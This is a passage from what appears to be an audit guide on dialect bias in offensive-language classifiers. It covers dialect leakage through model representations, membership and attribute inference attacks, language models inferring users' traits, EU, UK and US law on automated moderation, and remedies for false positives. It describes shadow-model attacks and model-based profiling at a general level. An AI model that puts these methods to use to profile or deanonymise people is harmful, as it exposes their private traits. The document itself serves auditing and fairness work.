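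Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested models trained on tasks unrelated to race. One model predicted whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other whether it had mentioned another user. Half of the tweets were in AAE and half in Standard American English, so guessing a tweet's dialect would be right 50% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg describe the trait as race, but their labels came from the dialect estimator of Blodgett and colleagues with an 80% cutoff, so the probe predicted dialect, and only for tweets at the two ends of the scale.

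They then tried to remove the trait with adversarial training, which developers also use to narrow error gaps. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the dialect from the representation while the main model is still learning. The main model adjusts its representation to minimise

(error on its own task) − λ × (error of the adversary)

where λ sets how much weight the model gives to defeating the adversary. The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, as if the dialect information had gone. But a new probe with the same design, trained after the model was finished, still beat guessing.

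The last column below converts each accuracy to the scale used for flags. It gives the chance that a post the probe labels AAE is actually in AAE, assuming that 20% of posts are in AAE and that the probe is equally accurate on both dialects.

| What the dialect prediction used | Accuracy | Chance that the post is in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet's own text | 83.9% | 56.6% |
| Representation from the mention model | 71.5% | 38.5% |
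| Representation from the emoji model | 64.5% | 31.2% |
| Emoji model after adversarial training | 56.0% | 24.1% |
| The same model, on 166,000 new tweets | 59.7% | 27.0% |
| Emoji model trained against five adversaries | 54.8% | 23.3% |

A probe of the ordinary emoji model is about as informative as one wrong flag, although it gives an answer for every post, not just the flagged ones. Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, but no version that Elazar and Goldberg tried removed all of it.

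They found that the tweets their probes consistently classified correctly used rarer words than other tweets. This is one likely reason the probes succeeded, since the model may not have seen those words often enough to learn to hide them. The correctly classified tweets included "My momma Bestfrand died" and "I want to be tan again". The second has no dialect grammar, which suggests that the probes also detect what people write about.

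Offensive language classifiers may reveal more about a user's dialect than the emoji model did. When Elazar and Goldberg made dialect correlate with emoji type in the training data, the probe's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. Dialect also correlates with the label in the Davidson and Founta collections. The main experiment used small models of an older type, but a probe of DeepMoji, a larger ready-made model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, reached 84.7%, about the same as predicting dialect from the tweet itself.

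An auditor checking a developer's claim to have removed dialect information should train a new probe on the finished model rather than accept the adversary's score. The auditor should also find out who can get the representations. The operator can run a probe, as can anyone who downloads the model or receives stored representations, but another developer who sees only the classifier's scores cannot.

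### Finding out whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. It is possible because models tend to be more confident about texts they trained on than about new ones. An attacker can train several "shadow" models similar to the target model on their own texts and record how these models score texts inside and outside their training sets, then look for the same difference in the target model's scores.

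The attacker already has the text, so the attack can only reveal that the text was in the training set. That reveals nothing new for a public collection such as OLID, which anyone can search, but it matters when the training set is private and its contents have something in common. For example, if an operator trained a classifier only on posts that moderators removed, showing that someone's harmless AAE post was in that set would reveal that the platform had once treated it as abuse.

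For their survey, Goswami and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on three transformer models trained on OLID. They also trained each model on a protected version of the data, in which they masked the names of people, organisations and places and added random spelling changes at a rate of 5%.

| Model | F1 | F1 with masking and noise | Membership inference (AUC) | Attribute inference (accuracy) |
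|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The survey's abstract gives higher figures, an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.75. Those come from a model that identifies writers' native languages, so an auditor shouldn't quote them for offensive language.

An attack with an AUC of 0.76 is clearly better than guessing, but it would not reliably identify many training texts. If its scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for training texts and one for other texts, it would find about 9% of the training texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 candidate texts, 100 of them from the training set, it would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag 99. An auditor should therefore report the share of training texts found at a low false alarm rate as well as the AUC.

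Masking and noise lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.07. Goswami and colleagues give only one result per model for each attack, rather than results before and after protection, so their experiment measures the loss in F1 but not how well the protection works. The protection would probably do little to hide dialect. Masking names would leave "talmbout" in place, and according to the survey itself, slang and phonetic spellings survive masking.

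### Which traits, and compared with what?

The attribute inference figures of 0.65 to 0.72 are hard to interpret because Zampieri and colleagues kept no user data, so OLID has no labels for users' traits. Goswami and colleagues write that their probes predicted protected attributes, "e.g., dialect, gender", but do not say which attribute they used for OLID or where its labels came from. If another model guessed the labels from the text, the accuracy measures how often the probes agreed with that model, not how often they were right about the users.

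The baseline is also missing. If the two groups were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, and an accuracy of 0.72 would be a substantial leak. If 80% of the tweets were in the standard variety, a probe with that accuracy would do worse than always answering "standard", which would be right 80% of the time. OLID's own labels have the same problem, because 620 of its 860 test tweets are inoffensive and a program that called every tweet inoffensive would have an accuracy of 0.72.

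The survey also reports attribute accuracy 0.03 to 0.08 below the membership AUC in all 18 combinations of its six tasks and three models. It does not explain why the results track each other so closely, and there is no obvious reason they should, because the two attacks target different information and use different measures. Until Goswami and colleagues publish the labels and baselines, the OLID figures are a reason to test a classifier for attribute leaks, but not evidence of how large the leaks are.

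### The claim that dialect errors lead to profiling

Goswami and colleagues also write that transformers often misclassify text rich in dialect, and that 73% of studies had such problems "leading to user profiling and computational privacy risks". The survey's own tables do not support this, so an auditor cannot cite it as proof that dialect errors cause profiling.

The survey counts 19 papers on offensive language identification. For this task, its table of privacy risks lists two papers under profiling, including the SOLID paper by Rosenthal and colleagues, and none under bias and discrimination. Across all risks, the table lists nine different papers for this task, which is 47% of 19. But another table marks profiling as "well-covered" for offensive language. The 73% figure may come from a different set of studies or a broader definition of the problem, but the survey doesn't specify either.

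The two researchers who sorted a sample of the papers agreed well (a kappa of 0.756), which supports their account of which subjects the papers discuss. Their agreement doesn't show that misclassified dialect caused anyone to be profiled. Testing that would require tracing wrong flags into account records and comparing what happened to the users, and the survey describes no such test. Its claim that misclassification leads to profiling is best treated as a plausible hypothesis, because there is little evidence about what happens after a classifier wrongly flags someone.

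### Asking a language model instead

Anyone who has a person's posts can skip the classifier and ask a language model about that person. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this on real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the traits in that test: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The test did not include ethnicity or dialect, so the 85% figure does not apply to them.

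*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a GPT-4 system whose inferences about Reddit users matched human judgement between 85% and 100% of the time, with better results when the system was more confident. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News with high precision. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that language models can infer ethnicity from names. Someone could combine these methods to guess the ethnicity of a pseudonymous writer without using an offensive language classifier.

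A single message reveals much less about a user. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues gave three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice, some of which included a cue that the user was Black. They asked each model to guess whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race.

| Cue in the request | LLaMA-3.1 guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
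|---|---|---|
| A statement that the user is Black | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| The request written in AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| A first name common among Black Americans | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations by a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% |

These were short requests that another model had translated into AAE, so a long history of real posts might produce more guesses. The low figures may not be failures, because AAE is weak evidence of race and GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when a request had no cue.

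*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg et al., 2026) used 10,000 real tweets by 1,000 people who had reported their own demographics in a survey, so its labels are reliable. When asked to infer users' traits from single posts, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed accurate largely because it guessed the most common group. Newer models may do better, and a model that refuses may still be able to infer the traits.

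A model can also treat dialects differently without guessing anyone's race. The third model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, OLMo-2, never inferred from AAE that a user was Black, but its advice changed more with dialect than the other models' did. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* concludes from the dialect gaps it found that models can infer who wrote a text from subtle markers. The OLMo-2 result suggests another explanation, that models react to the wording itself. Even if a moderator model answers "unknown" when asked to name the author's race, an auditor still has to compare its verdicts between dialects.

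The classifier therefore reveals little extra to someone who can read the posts. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, a model trained directly on the tweets recognised AAE far more often than a probe of the emoji model did. Building such a tool also takes little time or hardware. Emmery describes an earlier project in which training a model to predict gender from tweets took under 24 hours on an ordinary laptop, with labels taken from people who had mentioned their gender online.

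The dialect information a classifier leaks matters most when its scores are shared or kept without the text. An advertiser or outside risk-scoring company might receive an account's average toxicity score but none of its posts, or an operator might delete old posts and keep their scores. Another model that takes the scores as input could also pick up an unintended signal of dialect. For each recipient who gets scores or representations without the posts, the auditor should train a probe on exactly the data that recipient sees. No author should have texts in both the training and test sets, or the probe may succeed by recognising individual writers. The auditor should report the probe's accuracy for each dialect, next to the accuracy of always guessing the more common one.

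## Judging the processing under data protection and discrimination law

Suppose a woman in Brussels posts in Moroccan Arabic. A platform's classifier wrongly flags five of her posts within 90 days, and the platform's software then blocks her from posting for 30 days. No moderator reads the posts. The platform keeps the flags, the raw scores and the label "repeat offender". Whether this is lawful depends mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice has settled some of the points in rulings that bind national courts, and an audit report should distinguish these from points that rest on interpretation.

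### Profiling and accuracy

Counting a user's flags to decide whether they are a repeat offender is profiling under Article 4(4) of the GDPR. It is less clear whether scoring one post and discarding the score counts as profiling, since the score evaluates a text rather than a person. Profiling is not illegal in itself, but if the platform relies on "legitimate interests" to justify it, the user can object under Article 21, and the platform must stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

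Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate for their purpose, and the platform must show that they are. In Nowak (2017), a case about a candidate's exam script, the Court of Justice held that other people's assessments of a person can be personal data. The false label "repeat offender" is therefore inaccurate personal data.

Raw scores are harder to challenge as inaccurate, because a record that the classifier gave a post 0.83 remains true even if the post was harmless. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of medical software that puts a patient in a high-risk group for heart disease. That entry is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, because it stated only a probability. A platform could defend its scores in the same way. But under the guidelines, the right to correction also covers scores, and an audit showing that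 the classifier scores harmless posts in one dialect too high would undermine the claim that the probability was sound. The Court of Justice has not ruled on toxicity scores.

If the platform's policy bans all swearing, a flag on a friendly swear word is accurate, and the user has to challenge the rule itself as unfair or discriminatory. An auditor can tell whether the flag or the rule is at fault by labelling each text twice, once under the policy and once as a speaker of the dialect would take it. While the platform checks a disputed record, Article 18 lets the woman demand that it stop using the data, so the five flags arguably should not count towards another sanction in the meantime.

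### Whether a flag reveals ethnicity

Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice reads "reveal" broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian rule under which officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, were published online. The Court held that Article 9 covers data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, even if the data do not state it. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that the prohibition applies even if the company was not trying to obtain the revealed information. The information also does not have to be correct, so a platform cannot avoid the prohibition by arguing that its guess about a user was wrong.

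It is unclear how strong a hint must be before data counts as ethnic data. In case C-21/23 (2024), the Court treated online pharmacy orders as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customers who bought them, and it set no minimum probability. One wrong flag is only weak evidence that a post is in African American English (AAE), so it would be a stretch to call that flag ethnic data. A stored label "Moroccan Arabic" is a much stronger hint, while "Bavarian" suggests a region rather than an ethnic group.

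A very broad reading of special category data would be hard to apply, because it would cover every post in Moroccan Arabic even before a classifier processed it. The platform could point to the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Posting publicly in a dialect makes the words public, but it is open to interpretation whether doing so also makes the writer's ethnicity public in this sense. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by checking whether the platform stores a dialect or ethnicity field, and whether a probe can predict dialect from the stored scores.

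### Who or what took the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Case C-634/21 (2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied the bank with her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not object.

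In the Brussels case, the software imposed the block alone, so the first condition is met. The SCHUFA ruling matters more if the platform adds a moderator who approves whatever the score suggests. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review before deactivating some drivers was little more than symbolic. An auditor can test whether a review is more than symbolic by counting how often moderators overrule the classifier. In the hypothetical test at the start, 57% of the flags on AAE texts were wrong, so a moderator who upheld 95% of them would be doing little real review.

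It is unsettled whether a 30-day block is "similarly significant", and the Court of Justice has not ruled on account restrictions. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, which had automatically reduced the visibility of an account after its software flagged a post. The user, Danny Mekić, relied on the account for his work. The ruling is from a first-instance court in one country, and it supports a claim by someone who earns money through an account more strongly than one by an occasional user.

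If Article 22 applies, the platform may make the automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the user, authorised by law, or based on the user's explicit consent. When the platform relies on contract or consent, it must also offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. If the decision rests on special category data, the contract exception is not enough, and the platform needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Whether the data counts as revealing ethnic origin therefore affects whether automated suspension is lawful, as well as how carefully the platform must store the data.

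### The explanation the user can demand

Article 15 entitles the woman to a copy of her data, including flags and scores that the platform never showed her. For a decision under Article 22, it also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in C-203/22 (2025), after a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach that result, and a complex formula would not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome.

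A matched pair of messages can supply that kind of explanation for a language classifier. The platform could show the woman that her message scored 0.83 and the same message in standard Arabic scored 0.4. No court has required this, and a platform might reply that the Court meant changes to facts about a person, not to the wording of a post. If the platform claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. If the block is too minor for Article 22 to apply, her right to an explanation is less certain, but she still has the right to a copy of the scores.

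### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some protection whether or not Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account for breaking their rules. They must state the facts, the rule, the user's options for redress, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. Article 17 does not require them to disclose a score that has led to no restriction.

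Under Article 20 of the DSA, online platforms must accept free complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. Small and micro companies are mostly exempt. Users can also go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. These procedures help only if users can explain what a phrase means in their dialect. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A successful complaint reverses the restriction, but the DSA does not expressly require the platform to recalculate a reputation score, for which the GDPR's right to correction is better suited.

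Article 23 is also relevant to strike rules. Before suspending people who often post manifestly illegal content, a platform must consider how many such posts they made, what share of all their posts these make up, how serious the posts are and, where possible, what the person intended. A simple five-flag limit is based only on the number. Article 23 does not cover posts that are lawful but break the platform's own rules, which include most offensive language. For these posts, Article 14 requires only that the platform act diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to fundamental rights.

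Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. A dialect gap in Moroccan Arabic or between Bavarian and standard German would not appear in those figures.

### What the UK has changed

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since amended it. Guidance from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Content moderation and data protection* (2024), covers fairness, accuracy, retention and automated decisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *ICO releases guidance on content moderation and data protection* (2024), a platform that decides a user broke its rules must keep any record of this on the account accurate and up to date. That is close to a direct answer to the Brussels case, but the guidance is the regulator's reading of the law and does not bind a court.

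The ICO, in *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, tells platforms to assess each stage of their workflow separately, and defines "solely automated" as without meaningful human involvement. A platform would therefore need to assess the classifier's removal of a post separately from the later suspension of the account. The law firm EM Law (2024) summarises "similarly significant" effects as including decisions that lead to discrimination against users. On that reading, a dialect gap could help to bring a suspension under the rule on solely automated decisions.

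The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK, with effect from February 2026. Platforms no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based on special category data. It is unsettled whether inferred ethnicity counts as special category data, and so whether these stricter rules cover it. In July 2026, the ICO's page on moderation still cited the old Article 22, so an auditor should not copy its legal references.

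Firms can easily misjudge how much human involvement their decisions have. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The finding covers hiring, but the same definition of a solely automated decision applies to moderation.

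### When a dialect gap is discrimination

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive covers services available to the public, which probably include social media accounts, though the Court of Justice has not decided the point. Protecting users from abuse is clearly a legitimate aim, so a dispute would depend on whether a platform could achieve it while wrongly flagging fewer posts.

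In CHEZ (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and within reach elsewhere. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain of discrimination. By analogy, someone who writes in a dialect without belonging to the ethnic group associated with it could challenge a classifier. But in Jyske Finans (2017), the Court held that a single factor such as country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A platform could argue that dialect is also only one factor. The claimant would then need evidence that most of the people affected share an ethnic origin, which is harder to get if nobody has recorded their ethnicity or dialect.

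### Collecting sensitive data to test for bias

The audit methods above need dialect labels, which may be special category data. Until 2026, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Act lists recruitment and the examination of visa applications among its high-risk uses, but not ordinary content moderation. So a platform testing its own moderation classifier could not rely on Article 10(5), while a company selling a tool to score job applicants' posts probably could.

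*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the rules in Article 10(5) of the AI Act to a new Article 4a. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The first paragraph of Article 4a still covers providers of high-risk systems. The second extends the rules to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. A platform that runs somebody else's moderation model is therefore a deployer and can use the new rule.

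The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Article 4a adds that this matters especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a classifier uses an account's old flags to judge its new posts. The processing must also meet all the conditions in the table.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for a dialect test |
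|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try matched pairs first. They isolate the effect of dialect but do not show how many users it affects |
| Limits on re-use, with pseudonymisation and strong security | Keep the labels in a separate audit copy without account names |
| Documented access for authorised people only | Log who opens the labels, and bind annotators to confidentiality |
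| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Unclear for outside auditors and crowd workers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Set the retention period before testing, because each model update needs a new test |
| Written reasons why the data were necessary | Record what the matched pairs could not establish |

The ban on access by other parties could cause the most trouble, because in-group annotators often come from outside the operator's organization and an independent audit is more credible than an internal one. An operator might argue that a contractor working on its instructions is not an "other party". The article does not define the term, and there appears to be no ruling on it yet. It is safer to let annotators judge the texts inside the operator's own systems, without account names.

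The article permits testing, but its second paragraph states that it creates no obligation, so a platform can decline to look for a dialect gap without breaching it. Other duties may require some of this testing. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028.

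Some tests may not need Article 4a. If a dialect label does not reveal ethnic origin, an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR is enough. An operator that takes this view should apply it consistently, because it would be hard to defend treating "Moroccan Arabic" as harmless metadata in the production database but as too sensitive to collect for an audit. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 already allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin to monitor equality of treatment, provided they do not use the data for decisions about individuals.

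### The EU changes that are not yet law

The regulation that created Article 4a is one half of the EU's "digital omnibus". The other half, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, while the European Parliament did not yet have one and faced more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

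The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and rewriting Article 22. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation. A platform that replaces account names with codes in an audit sample still holds personal data if it can reverse the codes.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. But a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, still included an explanatory passage on the contract exception, indicating that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. If the final law adopts that idea, platforms will find it easier to defend automatic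 suspensions. Until then, an auditor should apply the GDPR as it stands.

### The United States

A user in Ohio with the same five wrong flags would have far fewer rights. The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and many let people opt out of profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. Virginia and Colorado, for example, limit these to matters such as loans, housing, insurance, education, employment and health care, and do not list the loss of a social media account. Many states also let people correct inaccurate personal data, which may cover a false "repeat offender" label even where the profiling rules do not.

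State laws often require consent to process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Colorado's rules extend this to inferences that a company uses to indicate a person's ethnicity, so a toxicity score that merely correlates with AAE would probably fall outside them. The Court of Justice instead looks at what the data reveal, whatever the company intended.

Discrimination law also has limited reach. Federal public accommodations law was written for places such as hotels and restaurants, and a federal court held in Noah v. AOL (2003) that it did not cover chat rooms. Section 1981, another civil rights statute, bans racial discrimination in contracts, but claimants must prove that the discrimination was intentional and would not have happened but for their race, so an unintended dialect gap would not qualify. In Newman v. Google, a federal judge in 2023 dismissed claims by Black and Hispanic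 creators that YouTube's algorithms had restricted their videos because of race, finding that the creators had not alleged enough facts. Dialect itself is not a protected trait either. In 1979, a federal judge ordered schools in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to take account of pupils' "Black English", but the order relied on a statute on language barriers in education.

Platforms have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from most liability for publishing or removing other people's posts. In Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook, the courts used it to dismiss a discrimination claim over a blocked page. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing which posts to show in a feed can be speech that the First Amendment protects. The Section 230 defence would be weaker for a platform that sold its own label "abusive user" to a background-check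 firm, because the section covers only information that someone else provided. This is inferred from the statute's wording and is not a court holding about toxicity scores.

US law offers the most protection in employment screening. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a racial group without a business need, even unintentionally. Federal guidelines compare groups' pass rates and, as a rule of thumb, treat a ratio below 80% as a warning. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with five flags in 20 posts. At the error rates used for the suspension example, 96.8% of harmless standard writers and 81.6% of harmless AAE writers would pass. The ratio is 84%, which is above the warning threshold, even though the employer would reject harmless AAE writers nearly six times as often. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they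 are statistically and practically significant, so an auditor should report rejection rates as well as pass rates. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases based on disproportionate exclusion low priority, which leaves most enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

A firm that compiles reports on applicants' posts for employers must also follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Employers must give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants can dispute errors with the firm. From January 2027, California will require employers covered by its privacy law to give notice before they use automated tools that replace or substantially replace human judgement in hiring. These employers will also have to explain on request how the tool reached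 its result.

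## Choosing and testing remedies

An operator that finds a dialect gap can change the training data, the training method, how it turns scores into decisions, or the records it keeps about users. A team that builds its own classifier would usually try these in that order, while one that buys a classifier can often change only the last two. Safeguards for records need no retraining, so an operator can introduce them while it works on the other changes.

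### New labels and new samples

If annotators who don't know African American English (AAE) mislabelled harmless texts, people who know the dialect can relabel them. *ModelCitizens* tested a related approach with in-group annotators, who belonged to the group that a post was about. The researchers trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the same posts with different sets of labels. Its accuracy was 64.3% without this training, 72.3% with labels from outsiders, 74.9% with a majority vote of all annotators, and 75.2% with in-group labels alone.

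Most of the gain came from having any labels for these posts. The test set had 669 posts, so the last two results differ by two posts. The test also treated the in-group labels as correct, which favours the model trained on them. The posts were machine-written statements about groups and weren't in dialect, so the experiment can't show how far relabelling would reduce false positives on AAE.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured false positives on AAE, but used software rather than AAE speakers to relabel tweets. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite the toxic AAE tweets in the Founta collection in standard English. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as non-toxic, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged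 12.7% of inoffensive AAE tweets, compared with 16.8% before the relabeling, while its F1 fell only from 0.923 to 0.916.

Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the 954 new labels and agreed with 84% of them on average, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 were wrong. GPT-3 also removed swear words, turning one idiom into "Retweet if you like this!", so some of the improvement probably comes from treating friendly swearing as harmless, which is a change of policy. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts. Collecting three judgements on each of the 8,260 tweets would require about 25,000 judgements.

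A team without the resources for this could start with reclaimed slurs. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, they caused most of one model's false positives on statements about Black people. Another model in that study, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. It made these errors about equally often whichever group the post mentioned, so relabelling only AAE texts would not remove them.

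Cheaper substitutes for annotators who know the dialect are less convincing. Telling outsiders that a tweet is in AAE makes them more lenient but not necessarily more accurate. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), an annotator without written criteria rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 because many AAE tweets were hard to understand. An annotator who had studied AAE and trained with the criteria gave a rating of 4.5, though higher confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) had language models rate toxicity in the role of Black or conservative annotators. The roles changed the ratings only slightly, and in some settings the effect was inconclusive.

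Relabelling doesn't fix a dataset that was collected using a list of slurs. For their Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues first used keywords to help choose 1,607 training tweets. In each of 25 rounds, they then trained a model on the tweets labelled so far, ran it on 100 million random tweets, labelled 100 from the highest-scoring tenth and added them to the training data. Among the hateful tweets, 7.5% of those in the keyword sample contained none of the keywords, against 72.5% in the sample the model had helped to choose. When the training sets were the same size and had the same share of hateful tweets, the more varied set gave better results on random tweets.

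This method still misses abuse that the model scores low, because annotators see only high-scoring texts. It also isn't designed to collect ordinary, harmless posts in a dialect, so a team that wants fewer false positives should add a random sample of them.

### Training methods from 2020 to 2024

Because relabelling is expensive, researchers also tried to train fairer classifiers on the flawed labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* did this with adversarial training, the method that Elazar and Goldberg tried, which trains the classifier to make dialect harder for a second network to detect. The training gave 95% of the weight to hiding dialect and 5% to predicting the toxicity label. On the Founta collection, false positives for AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson collection, false positives rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but this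 amounts to only about two tweets, because about 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set had a toxic label and only 49 were labelled harmless. The method did not remove dialect either, as the second network's accuracy fell by at most about ten points. Longer training made the classifier much worse.

Zhou and colleagues tried two other methods with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. In debiased training, they train the full classifier alongside a small model that receives only the dialect estimate. The small model accounts for what dialect alone can predict, so the full classifier learns from the rest of the text. The team discards the small model after training. In filtering, the team tracks a classifier's confidence in each label during training and keeps only the hardest third of the examples. The easy examples may be easy because a shortcut, such as dialect, predicts the label.

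Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a classifier to detect AAE as well as offensiveness, hoping it would learn to tell the two apart. The tasks shared one transformer but had separate output layers, and the dialect layer was not used to judge new posts. They also trained a version without the dialect task on five aspects of each post: whether it was offensive, whether the offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group.

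| Method | Training data | AAE false positives before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial training | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Debiased training | Founta | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Filtering, hardest third kept | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Machine relabelling | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Learning dialect and offensiveness | Social media posts | 37.2% | 35.4% |
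| Learning five aspects, no dialect | Social media posts | 37.2% | 33.1% |

The studies used different models and data, so only rows with the same starting rate are comparable. Relabelling worked best in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Spliethöver and colleagues got their best result without dialect labels, but their classifier still wrongly flagged AAE posts more often than other posts (33.1% compared with 18.1%).

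A remedy that lowers the false positive rate on labelled tweets may not narrow the gap between groups of users. Zhou and colleagues ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people. Filtering left the gap almost unchanged at 5.3 percentage points, while relabelling reduced it to 3.7. These rates include correct flags, so real differences in content could explain part of the gap.

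Many of these tests were also too small. To detect a fall from 16.8% to 12.7% with separate samples, a team needs about 1,140 inoffensive AAE texts for each version of the classifier. If both versions judge the same texts and disagree on 6% of them, about 270 texts are enough. The team should also train each version several times. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) tested a training penalty for scoring AAE and other tweets differently. Over ten runs on the Founta collection, the classifier trained with this penalty had an average F1 of 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so some runs must have failed completely.

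### What researchers have tried on language models

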